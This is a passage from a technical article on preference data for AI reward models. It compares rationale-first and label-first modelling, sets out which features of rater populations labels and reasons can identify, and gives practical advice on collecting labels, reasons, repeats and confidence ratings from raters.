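The proof that the two orders are equal assumes a perfect fit. In a real model, the factorisation determines which errors affect the predicted label. Suppose a rationale-first model has learned correctly which label goes with each reason, but generates "it is short" 54% of the time instead of 44%, and "it is thorough" 16% of the time instead of 26%. Its predicted share for A rises from 0.74 to 0.84. A label-first model with equally large errors in its rationales can still predict 0.74, because it predicts the label before generating a reason. For the same reason, its rationales cannot correct a mistake in the label.

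A rationale-first model can also write a reason that no rater gave, such as "A has a friendlier tone". This reason has probability zero in the table, so the data do not define the probability that a rater prefers A given this reason. The model will still output a value for it, but that value depends on how the network generalises from reasons it has seen, and the equivalence proof does not constrain it.

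The two orders also make different use of incomplete records. If a developer has 100,000 labels and reasons for only 5,000 of them, a label-first model can learn p(y|x) from all 100,000 and p(r|x, y) from the 5,000. Both parts of a rationale-first model need reasons, so it can use only the 5,000 unless the developer fills in the missing reasons. Since written reasons are rare in preference data, this is a considerable advantage for label-first models.

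### Experiments on the order

Researchers were choosing between these orders well before language models became judges. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (2018) aimed to predict labels together with human experts' explanations for them, and its formula put the label first. *e-SNLI* (2018), which added written explanations to a large natural language inference dataset, tried both orders. It called explaining first more natural, since a person would think of the explanation and then decide. It also noted that a reader can usually tell from an explanation which label it is for.

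Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared the two orders using T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. Their label-first model wrote a label and then a rationale. Their rationale-first system used two models in sequence: the first wrote a rationale, and the second chose a label after reading it. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

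| Dataset | Label only | Label-first | Rationale-first pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0 | 90.8 | 89.1 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 45.5 |

The pipeline did worst on every dataset, but it differed in more than order, because its second model read the rationale without the original question. Without the question, a rationale such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is not enough to make sense of the choice. With human rationales, adding the question raised accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 from 84.8% to 90.4%.

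Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) ran a cleaner comparison in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, where the label stage saw both the question and the explanation. Again with T5, the rationale-first system still reached only 56.0% on CoS-E v1.0, against 65.1% for label-first. They suspected the label stage did worse because it was trained on human explanations but tested on machine-written ones. When they retrained it on explanations from the first stage, its accuracy rose to 65.1%, matching label-first. On CoS-E v1.11 it rose from 46.9% to 55.9%, against 57.7% for label-first, and on e-SNLI from 89.2% to 90.3%, against 90.8%.

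Most of the deficit therefore came from reasons that no person had written, and little came from the order. Jang and Lukasiewicz still favour label-first, because it reaches about the same accuracy without generating explanations for the whole training set. *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (2020) describes a similar mismatch, in which the explanations used in training come from a generator that knows the correct label, but those used in testing do not.

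Human rationales look far more useful than generated ones. On CoS-E v1.0, a model given the question and a human rationale was right 90.4% of the time, against 69.2% with the question alone, but people had written those rationales to explain the correct answer. On e-SNLI, a model that read only the human rationale found the right label 97.7% of the time. A model that writes its own rationale cannot get this information about the label, since nobody has told it the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues make a related argument for label-first, that a model can hardly explain a label before deciding, at least implicitly, which label to explain.

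#### Splitting the label and the reason between two models

In *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023) applied the label-first split more literally. They trained one model for p(y|x) and another for p(r|x, y), starting from 100 human-written examples per class. They then repeatedly trained each model on its own predictions for unlabelled data. Finally, they used the two models as teachers, whose labels and rationales trained a single student model to generate both.

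Averaged over three datasets, the student chose the correct label 69.3% of the time. A single model trained in the usual way on the same few examples scored 63.5%, and one that also trained on its own predictions scored 68.1%. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written text, the student's rationales scored 20.7, against 15.6 and 15.1 for the single models. The experiment supports learning labels and rationales separately when examples are scarce. It does not compare label-first with rationale-first, because the single models also wrote the label before the rationale.

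Putting the label first also doesn't guarantee that the reason depends on it. Veerubhotla and colleagues replaced the label a model had chosen with each of the alternatives and let it write a reason. A single model wrote a different reason for every label in only 73% of cases, compared with 89% for the student. Much of this improvement came from a training penalty for cases where the reason-writing teacher was confident without having seen a label.

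Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for a link by adding random noise to the input of their label-first models. Labels and rationales broke down at about the same level of noise. This would probably not happen if the label and rationale had nothing in common inside the model, but it doesn't show that the rationale describes how the model chose the label. *NILE* (2020) goes further, arguing that neither order gives a natural way to test how much a prediction depends on its explanation.

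All of these datasets have an official correct answer, and the experiments measure how often a model finds it. The results are good evidence about error and mismatch, but they provide none about which order of rationale and label best predicts how raters split when they validly disagree.

### Whether the reason produces the label

As with the counts in the pet example, two causal pictures fit the brevity table equally well:

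- Reason produces label: reason → label
- Values produce both: label ← values → reason

When a rater's values produce both the rationale and the label, she also fits her rationale to the label she has chosen. That is why nobody in the example writes "it is thorough" next to A.

The pictures imply different results if someone supplies the reason. Suppose the developer tells every rater that B is thorough, and they all accept this. If reasons produce labels in the way the table suggests, everyone now chooses B and the share for A falls from 0.74 to 0. If values produce both reasons and labels, the raters already knew that B was thorough and had weighed it, so the share stays at 0.74.

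A rationale-first model always fits the first picture, whether or not the raters do, because its label follows from the rationale it has written. If somebody changes that rationale to "it is thorough", the model switches to B. This is the right prediction for a rater who came up with those words herself, since they are evidence of what she values, but it may be badly wrong for a rater who only heard them from someone else.

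Real data probably contain both patterns. If some raters had missed the error in B, telling them about it could change their labels. The explanations that Jiang and colleagues collected also contain information that the labels leave out. For 16 of the 122 items, people chose the same label for different reasons, as when one rater chooses A because it is short and another because it is correct. People chose only one label in 83% of responses, even though the instructions allowed several. Most people were fairly sure of their own answer, and much of the variation was between people.

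### Keeping the same rater across questions

Rationale-first and label-first models treat each prompt separately, so each run in effect samples a new rater. A rater-conditioned model can keep the value type fixed across prompts. Suppose a second pair of responses has the same probabilities as the brevity example, and each rater's two choices are independent given their value type. The fraction of raters who prefer the long response both times is then 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.50² = 0.106. Two separate runs of either of the other models would both pick the long response with probability only 0.26² ≈ 0.068. These models match the share of raters who prefer the long response on each pair, but underestimate how often the same raters are in the minority on both.

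Keeping p(v) separate also lets the developer change the mix of raters without retraining the model. If half the users of a product value thoroughness, the share for A becomes 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70. But nobody records v, so the developer has to infer it, typically from several labels by the same rater, and the inferred groups may not match anyone's values.

The best factorisation depends on what the developer wants from the model:

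| Purpose | Factorisation | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact or a calculation | Rationale-first | Sound reasons lead to the same answer, and writing them out helps to find it |
| Predicting the rater share cheaply | Label-first | The share is available before the model writes a reason |
| Training on many labels and few reasons | Label-first | Records without reasons still improve the label prediction |
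| Explaining a verdict to a reader | Label-first | The model writes the reason for a known label, though it may still ignore that label |
| Simulating one unspecified rater | Rationale-first or label-first | One sampled reason and label represent one random rater |
| Simulating the same rater across several questions | Rater-conditioned | The value type stays fixed between prompts |
| Changing the mix of raters | Rater-conditioned | The developer can adjust p(v) directly |
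| Learning about a rater from the reason she wrote | Rater-conditioned | The reason can update the estimate of her values |

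## Working out what the data can identify

More data does not always help a developer infer raters' value types from their labels and rationales. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. If two different populations of raters would produce data with the same distribution, the developer cannot tell which population they have, however much of that data they collect.

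### Wavering raters and divided raters

Suppose 60% of the labels comparing responses A and B favour A. Every rater might have a 0.6 chance of choosing A each time she sees the pair, or 60% of raters might always choose A and 40% always choose B. One label from each anonymous rater can't tell us which is true, because 60% of the labels would favour A in either case.

The labels identify the rater share, which is 0.60 in both populations, and that is enough for a developer who only wants to predict the share. Personalising an assistant also requires knowing which population the raters belong to, because divided raters, unlike wavering raters, have lasting preferences to learn.

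A second label from the same rater settles the matter. Suppose each rater judges two equivalent comparisons, worded differently but offering the same choice.

| Labels from one rater | Wavering population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| One of each | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both B | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general measure. They score a label as +1 for A and −1 for B, and define persistent disagreement as the variance between raters in their average answer. They prove that

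persistent disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two different raters disagree − rate at which one rater disagrees with herself)

Two different raters disagree 48% of the time in both populations. In the wavering population, a rater also disagrees with herself 48% of the time, so persistent disagreement is 0, whereas in the divided population a rater never disagrees with herself, so persistent disagreement is 0.96.

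The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given her stable tastes. If raters remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent, a population whose raters waver will look like one divided by stable tastes. Rewording the comparison makes this less likely, but if the new wording changes something raters care about, their answers can change even though their tastes are stable, which will make them appear to waver.

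Some raters may have no preference. If 20% always choose A and the other 80% choose at random because the form requires an answer, A gets 60% of the labels. Repeating the comparison would show that most of these raters are inconsistent, but not whether they are indifferent or have real preferences that change. A "no preference" button would separate these two cases. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated labels and such a button to learn the average preference, the persistent disagreement and the amount of indifference.

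They also simulated a developer who must decide whether to average out the disagreement on a comparison, personalise, or ask further questions. With 512 anonymous labels per comparison, the decisions were about as good as guessing. They became reliable only when the developer added repeated labels and labels with the option to abstain. The simulated raters obeyed the theory's assumptions, so the simulation checks the mathematics but is no evidence about real raters. Persistent disagreement can also come from lasting false beliefs or misread instructions rather than from different values.

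### What anonymous labels reveal across many responses

With more than two responses, anonymous labels can sometimes reveal that raters differ. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) compares one rater who likes both iced and hot coffee with two raters, one who likes only iced and one who likes only hot. Each simulated rater has a preference distribution p over temperatures, and chooses coffee A over coffee B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with log p as the score.

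The paper's formulas imply that if one rater likes both hot and iced coffee, a lukewarm coffee, halfway between her two favourites, beats the iced one 2% of the time and the hot one 4%. If one rater likes hot coffee and another likes iced, the lukewarm coffee beats the iced one 60% of the time and the hot one 43%, because the first rater chooses lukewarm over iced and the second chooses lukewarm over hot.

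These figures differ even without rater identifiers, so a developer could in principle tell the two cases apart. The problem comes from fitting a single-rater model to labels from two raters. In the experiment, that model served lukewarm coffee, which neither rater liked. A model that allowed for two raters recovered both tastes without identifiers.

The team then tried language models with two simulated raters, one preferring sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other sentences of 30 to 50. After training on 32,768 comparisons, each labelled by one of the two at random, the model often wrote sentences of medium length. When a single rater with both tastes labelled the comparisons, the model learned to write both short and long sentences. The method that had separated the two coffee drinkers failed on this larger problem, so a difference between raters may be hard to extract even when the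 data contain it.

Some populations of raters can't be told apart, however many pairs of responses they compare. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers raters whose scores are weighted sums of known features, such as length. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite, the raters split 50 to 50 on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about any of the features.

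A choice among three responses can distinguish explanations that otherwise fit the data equally well. In an invented example, half the raters score a short, a medium and a long response −2, 0 and 2, and the other half score them 2, 0 and −2. Each rater picks each response with probability proportional to e raised to the score they gave it.

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
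| Opposite tastes | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| No preference | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that if infinitely many raters each choose once among three responses, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the scores be linear in the features, that choices have the form of randomness used in the example, and that the features vary enough in every direction. It also requires that a rater's weights be independent of the responses she sees and that the distribution of weights not have extremely heavy tails.

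The assumption about randomness matters. Suppose each rater's taste for short or long responses were drawn anew every time she answered. One choice per rater would still give 44%, 12% and 44%, just as if her taste were permanent. A choice among three responses can therefore replace a second label from the same rater only if the developer already knows how random an individual's choices are.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per rater. Their method sorts raters into types while training a language model for each type. Its accuracy for the opposite personalities was 51.5% and 55.0% when raters chose between two responses, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Even with three responses, accuracy stayed below the 71% to 77% achieved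 by training on plentiful data with the true types known.

The alternative is to ask each rater for many comparisons. If scores are linear, each rater must make as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, which is impractical for a large reward model. *Preference Completion* (2015) shows that pooling comparisons across raters reduces the number each must make if everyone's tastes combine the same few underlying dimensions. With at least as many raters as items, the number needed from each rater grows roughly with the number of dimensions instead of the number of items.

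### Three observations of the same rater

If raters belong to a few value types, three observations of each rater can be enough to recover the types without any assumption about scores. This follows from a theorem by J. Kruskal, which Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) apply to many kinds of statistical models in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. The theorem requires the observations to be conditionally independent, meaning that once a rater's type is known, one of her answers gives no further information about the others.

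In the brevity example, one type makes up 60% of raters and chooses the long response with probability 0.10, while the other makes up 40% and chooses it with probability 0.50. We contrast this population with one split evenly between types whose probabilities are about 0.064 and 0.456, assuming that every comparison offers an equivalent choice.

| Share of raters who choose the long response | 60–40 population | 50–50 population |
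|---|---|---|
| In one comparison | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| In both of two comparisons | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| In all of three comparisons | 5.1% | 4.8% |

Two labels per rater show that raters differ in stable ways, but these labels are consistent with both populations. Telling the populations apart requires a third label from each rater. The difference is small even then, so a developer would need several thousand raters to detect it with any confidence.

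Kruskal's theorem also covers comparisons that are not equivalent. For each observation, write a table with one row per value type, listing the probability of each possible answer. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that no set of k rows contains a row that is a weighted sum of the others. With r types and three observations, the data identify the tables and the size of each type if

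k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2

For two types, the ranks have to add up to 6. A table with two rows has rank at most 2, so the tables for all three observations must have rank 2. They do if the two types answer each comparison with different probabilities.

Identifying more types requires more labels per rater. Allman and colleagues show that five labels per rater suffice for three or four types, and seven labels suffice for five to eight types, except when the probabilities coincide in special ways. Counting unknowns can mislead. With three types and four labels, the label patterns provide 15 independent numbers for 14 unknowns, yet the data do not identify the types.

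The theorem assumes that the developer knows the number of types, and it doesn't establish what each type values. For example, the data might show that 40% of raters often choose long responses, but the developer still has to work out why.

### Whether a rationale counts as an observation

If a rationale were independent of the label given the rater's value type, one label and its rationale would provide two of the three observations. But raters usually write the rationale to fit the label, so the two are not independent. In the brevity example, 10% of the raters who prize brevity choose B, and the same 10% write "it is thorough". If the label and rationale were independent within this group, only 1% would do both.

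Ignoring the dependence between a rater's label and her reason can lead a developer to infer types of rater that don't exist. Suppose every rater picks A with probability 0.6 each time she is asked, then writes a reason that restates her choice. The label and the reason will always agree, favouring A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A developer who treated the reason as a second independent answer would conclude that some raters prefer A and others prefer B, although no rater has a stable preference.

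The safer approach is to treat a label and its reason as one observation with more possible outcomes. In the brevity example, the three outcomes are "A, it is short", "A, it is correct" and "B, it is thorough". This can still help meet Kruskal's condition, which for three value types requires the ranks of three observations to sum to at least 8. A bare label has two possible outcomes, so its rank is at most 2 and three labels reach at most 6. With reasons, each observation has three possible outcomes, so the sum can reach 9.

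The gain depends on raters giving different reasons for the same label. If everyone who chooses A writes "A is better", the label and rationale together still take only two values. The three observations must also come from different prompts and be independent given the rater's type. A rater who reuses a favourite phrase across prompts violates this independence.

Even when rationales vary usefully, the developer cannot read a rater's value type directly from them. The developer needs p(r|x, v), the probability that a rater of type v would write rationale r about prompt x. One rater may call a response "honest" because it is accurate, and another because it is blunt. The theorem lets the developer learn these probabilities from the data in principle, but real rationales have too many wordings to tabulate and the probabilities change with the prompt, so the developer has to group rationales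 and generalise from other prompts. If the developer uses a language model that treats the same words as always expressing the same values, its errors carry over into the inferred types.

### What more labels cannot settle

Adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score changes no prediction, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A model could add 10 to the score of every response about cooking and subtract 10 from the score of every response about law, and its predictions would stay the same. So a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another does not show which response is better for its prompt.

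A similar problem arises in comparing raters. Suppose one rater's scores for A and B differ by 2, so she chooses A 88% of the time. Another rater cares ten times as much, with a difference of 20, but her choices are ten times as noisy, so she also chooses A 88% of the time. Even unlimited labels from both cannot show who would lose more if the assistant gave answer B.

*Preference Identification* (2018) finds that enough choices between pairs can reveal one person's ranking as closely as desired, under fairly general conditions, but that recovering the scores behind the ranking is harder. Researchers often set these scores by convention. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), for example, sets each person's average score across all items to zero. This does not affect anyone's ranking, but it provides no evidence that the same score means the same benefit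 for two people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that standard training methods therefore cannot reliably find the language model with the highest average score across users.

A rationale such as "I could lose my job over this advice" seems to show how much is at stake for the rater. Using such rationales to compare the stakes for different raters requires assuming that they use strong language to the same degree.

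#### Values and mistakes

We also cannot tell from labels alone whether a rater has unusual values or has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward function and outputs the observed behaviour.

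Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. A rater who always picks the longer response might like length and choose sensibly, or she might dislike length and always pick the opposite of what she wants. The second account reverses both the reward function and the planner, which takes only a short addition to a program that describes the first. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second account is therefore about as simple as the first, although their argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition. They already assume complete knowledge of the rater's behaviour, so watching her for longer would not help.

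Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that inferring values requires normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot justify. Some assumptions are still better than others. People routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. The result also applies to rationales, because writing a reason is behaviour too. To use a rationale as evidence, a developer has to assume that raters usually describe their values sincerely and accurately, which they do not always do.

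One workable assumption concerns what raters know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. The adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did in a test where raters were likely to be unreliable.

Labels alone cannot show how many of the raters who chose a response with an error noticed the error, but separate information about the raters can help. Suppose 30% of raters choose the faulty response. If a separate test shows that 20% of raters overlook such errors, and those raters always choose the faulty response, then the remaining 10% chose it knowingly. They make up one eighth of the raters who noticed the error. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the test and on the assumption about what inattentive raters choose. Rationales can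 also help. If a rater writes "I saw the wrong date, but I still prefer the detail", that is good evidence that the rater noticed the error. A rationale that doesn't mention the error is much weaker evidence that the rater missed it, since raters rarely list everything they saw.

### When raters choose their own prompts

Even the share of users who prefer a given answer can be identified only if the labels come from a suitable mix of raters. Suppose 10% of users are medical experts, and on a specialist question 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer a technical answer. The share among all users is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. But if users label answers to their own questions, and experts write 90% of the specialist ones, the share in the labels will be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

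Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of causal inference. The prompt and responses are like a medical treatment, and the label is the outcome. They want to know what label a rater would give to a pair she has not seen. Their account rests on these assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the one the rater would give to that prompt and pair of responses.
- Unconfoundedness: the texts a rater sees are unrelated to her preferences.
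- Positivity: every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing.
- Latent sufficiency: a set of underlying features, such as topic, accuracy and length, captures everything about the texts that affects their scores.
- Latent positivity: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

Given consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity, the average label on a pair equals the average the whole population would give. Positivity is unrealistic for text, because no dataset can include every possible response. Replacing it with latent sufficiency and latent positivity lets the developer predict labels for a new pair from old pairs with the same features. If unconfoundedness fails because experts write their own prompts, the developer can still compare experts with other experts, provided the data record who is an expert and experts see every combination of features.

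The paper's first experiment tests what happens when some combinations are scarce. The team scored each response one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and used these scores to generate labels. They then trained reward models on datasets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar test pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
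|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Performance on similar pairs barely changes, so an ordinary test would miss the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset the team drew its examples from. The correlation is never perfect at any level in the table, so both qualities remain identifiable, but the model sees too few examples that separate them.

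The second experiment uses the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with synthetic labels added so that every pair has a label for each goal. The team varied how often a simulated rater's goal matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always. When it always matched, models predicted the labels well for familiar combinations of goal and prompt type, but were right less than 55% of the time on unfamiliar ones, such as a rater focused on helpfulness judging a prompt written to elicit harm.

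Accuracy improved with more mismatched cases in the training data. A model with a shared representation of the text and separate outputs for the two goals did better than the simplest model, which received the rater's goal as an extra input. Under strong confounding, the best results came from adding a second network that predicted the rater's goal from the shared representation, while the main network was trained to make that prediction difficult. This makes the model less likely to use the type of prompt as a substitute for the rater's goal.

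All three models were given each rater's goal, which real datasets seldom record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that rationales could help reveal it, but did not test this. Even perfect rationales would not fill every gap in the data. If no rater focused on helpfulness judges a harmful prompt, those raters' reasons on other prompts can suggest what they would choose, but the developer has to assume that the same reasoning applies to harmful prompts.

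The table below sets out what each quantity requires.

| Quantity wanted | Data needed | Whether rationales help |
|---|---|---|
| Rater share for a pair | One label each from randomly assigned raters | Not needed |
| Stable or wavering preferences | Two labels from the same rater on equivalent comparisons | Not if the reason only restates the label |
| Indifference | An option to give no preference | Yes, if raters say that they do not mind |
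| Two value types and their sizes | Three conditionally independent observations per rater | Yes, if reasons vary among raters with the same label |
| One rater's full ranking | Many varied comparisons, or fewer if raters share a few dimensions of taste | Possibly, once the developer knows how words relate to values |
| Preferences on prompts that a rater would not write | Random assignment of prompts, with varied combinations of features | They may reveal the rater's goal but cannot replace missing combinations |
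| Values or mistakes | Evidence of what the rater knew, and an assumption about how she chooses | Yes, if she mentions the relevant fact and is sincere |
| Strength of preference between people | An assumption that puts their scores on a common scale | Only if people use strong language alike |
| Scores across different prompts | Judgments that compare responses across prompts, or a convention | Only if the reasons make such comparisons |

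## Collecting labels and reasons from raters

A developer has to decide what to record before rating begins, because nobody can later reconstruct a missing rater identifier or find out what reason a rater would have written if asked.

### Raters, items and identifiers

A developer can estimate the rater share by giving the same item to several raters, though a handful of raters gives only a rough figure. If 60% of the population prefers response A, the share in a sample of five raters has a typical error of 22 percentage points. The error falls to 15 points with ten raters and 5 with a hundred. Extra raters on one item leave less money for other items, so a developer can assign a few raters to most items and many to a chosen subset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a dataset in which at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts.

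Giving each rater several items helps separate lasting preferences from wavering ones, especially if some are repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests repeating 5–8% of each rater's items after at least 20 other items, preferably in a different session. In a project that buys 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds 500 labels and $250.

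They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater for judging an individual's consistency. At a repetition rate of 5%, each rater has to label 300 to 400 items, which suits a small permanent team better than a crowd whose members each do twenty comparisons. Repeats in a crowd can still show how consistent the raters are as a group.

The developer needs to store a rater identifier with each label so that one rater's labels can be linked. A random number for each rater is enough and is easy to add. It doesn't reveal who the rater is, but her written reasons might, so someone should check them for personal details before publication.

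### Excerpts, free text and checklists

A reason can be an excerpt from the text, a sentence in the rater's own words or an item ticked on a list. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. A program can check that an excerpt comes from the page and measure how much two raters' excerpts overlap. The team avoided free text because earlier projects that required it had received many useless answers that were hard to filter out. They also rejected single keywords, which reveal little about a rater's thinking.

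Excerpts work less well when the reason is that something is missing. One irrelevant passage doesn't prove that the rest of a page is irrelevant, and a rater who prefers response A because B lacks a warning has nothing in B to copy. An excerpt also shows what a rater noticed but not what she thought of it, which she could explain in free text. Two raters who disagree about disciplining a pet might both copy the sentence that calls it unacceptable, one because she agrees and the other because he finds it preachy.

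A checklist is quick to fill in and produces categories that a developer can count. But it also suggests reasons, so a rater who never thought about tone may tick "tone" because she sees it on the list. The developer also has to choose the categories before knowing which values divide the raters. One solution is to collect free text in a pilot, build the list from it and keep a box for other reasons. Kutlu and colleagues describe a similar form in an Arabic search project, where assessors who rejected a page picked a reason from a list or wrote their own if none fitted.

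### Reason before or after the choice

Asking for the reason first may make a rater think harder, but it may also change what she prefers. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted and rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' rankings. The average was 0.11 for students who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. This suggests that looking for reasons changed the second group's ratings. It doesn't prove that they misjudged their own tastes, because experts have no authority over what a student enjoys.

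If the rater chooses before writing her reason, she can react as a user would, since users rarely write a justification before deciding whether they like an answer. But her reason may then become a defence of a choice she has already made. We think choosing first is usually better for a preference model that should predict users' reactions. Writing the reason first makes more sense when raters are checking facts.

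A rater who knows that the form will ask for a reason may pick the response that is easier to defend, even if she chooses before writing the reason. The developer can test for this by asking only a random half of the raters for reasons. If the two halves split differently between A and B, the request for a reason has affected the labels.

### Ties, strength and confidence

Kutlu and colleagues offered no neutral option, to make undecided raters lean one way. That is reasonable if every page is either relevant or not, but when raters are reporting their own preferences, a forced choice hides indifference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding "unsure" or "cannot judge", tracking how often raters use it, and not penalising those who do. They cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers. "Both are equally good", "both are unacceptable"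 and "I can't judge" mean different things, so each should be a separate option.

Raters who are forced to choose guess mostly on pairs where the responses are close, and wrong labels on those pairs can be especially harmful. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs before training reward models. The models lost almost all of their ability to separate preferred from rejected responses when the reversed pairs were those with the smallest score gaps, but kept most of it when they were those with the largest gaps. Guessing would reverse only about half of the labels, so the experiment overstates the harm from guessing.

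Raters can also report how strongly they prefer a response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons in which raters choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Raters from one contractor mostly chose "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". The team suggests that the contractors may have trained their raters differently, or that the second group had easier prompts. Either way, a developer should not assume that "better" means the same thing in both groups.

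A rater's confidence is different from the strength of her preference, since she can be certain that her preference is slight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the open question of whether developers should weight labels by raters' confidence. They could give less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle know.

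When raters validly disagree, weighting their labels by confidence changes what the model predicts. Suppose 60 raters choose A with a confidence of 0.6 and 40 choose B with a confidence of 0.9. The weighted totals are 60 × 0.6 = 36 and 40 × 0.9 = 36, so a 60% majority becomes a tie. A developer might want more confident raters to count for more, but the model would then no longer predict the share of raters who choose A.

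Confidence ratings can be useful even when an item has no correct answer, if each rater estimates how likely she is to make the same choice again. Repeating some items then shows whether her estimates are accurate.

### What asking for reasons did to relevance judgments

The most detailed evidence on what happens when raters have to give reasons comes from web search. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a description of what someone was searching for. They collected five judgments on each of 700 pages for each version of the task and compared them with official judgments from TREC, a US government programme for evaluating search engines. Kutlu and colleagues describe the same experiment at greater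 length.

| Version of the task | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of five raters combined |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 65% | 86% |
| Label with an excerpt | 80% | 92% |
| Label with an excerpt, after removing outlying excerpts | | 96% |
| Label with an excerpt, then review by others | 85% with one reviewer | 96% with four reviewers |

The team ignored the excerpts when it calculated these figures, so the rise from 65% to 80% came from asking for an excerpt, not from using it. Workers may have read more carefully, or been less tempted to click at random because they had to give a plausible excerpt. Careless workers may also have avoided the excerpt version, which paid the same five cents for what looked like more work. Kutlu and colleagues checked part of the data and found that experienced workers did a similar share of the work in both versions. Accuracy was higher with excerpts among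 both experienced and inexperienced workers. Experience is therefore an unlikely explanation, but careless workers may still have avoided the excerpt version.

Kutlu and colleagues also cite less encouraging results with free text. In one image-labelling study, asking for justifications did not by itself improve accuracy. In a language task, justifications and counterarguments improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it more.

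Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per task when they had to copy an excerpt from the page and 27 when they didn't. They were 8% of the workers but made about half of the judgments. Even they were slower with excerpts at first. In an earlier study of film reviews, marking excerpts doubled the annotation time. Writing a sentence about one's values probably takes longer than copying one, so a written reason would probably add more than two seconds.

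#### Using reasons to combine labels

The team also used the excerpts to decide which labels to keep. For each page, a program found the two most similar excerpts and set a threshold at or just below their similarity. It then kept only the labels whose excerpts were at least that similar to another excerpt. This raised the accuracy of five combined raters from 92% to 96%, but Kutlu and colleagues report that the same filter reduced accuracy in another of their studies.

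The filter could discard valid labels when raters disagree. Suppose three raters prefer A and copy the same sentence about an animal's pain, while two prefer B and each copy a different sentence. The filter would keep the three similar excerpts and discard the other two labels, so a 3–2 split would look unanimous.

The accuracy figures measure how often judgments match one official answer. They are good evidence that asking for a reason can reduce careless mistakes, but they don't show that the reasons reveal raters' values.

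### Letting raters read each other's reasons

In the review version, other workers saw the first rater's label and excerpt and could confirm or change the label. The first raters mislabeled 22% of the pages. Reviewers corrected 82% of these errors and introduced no new ones.

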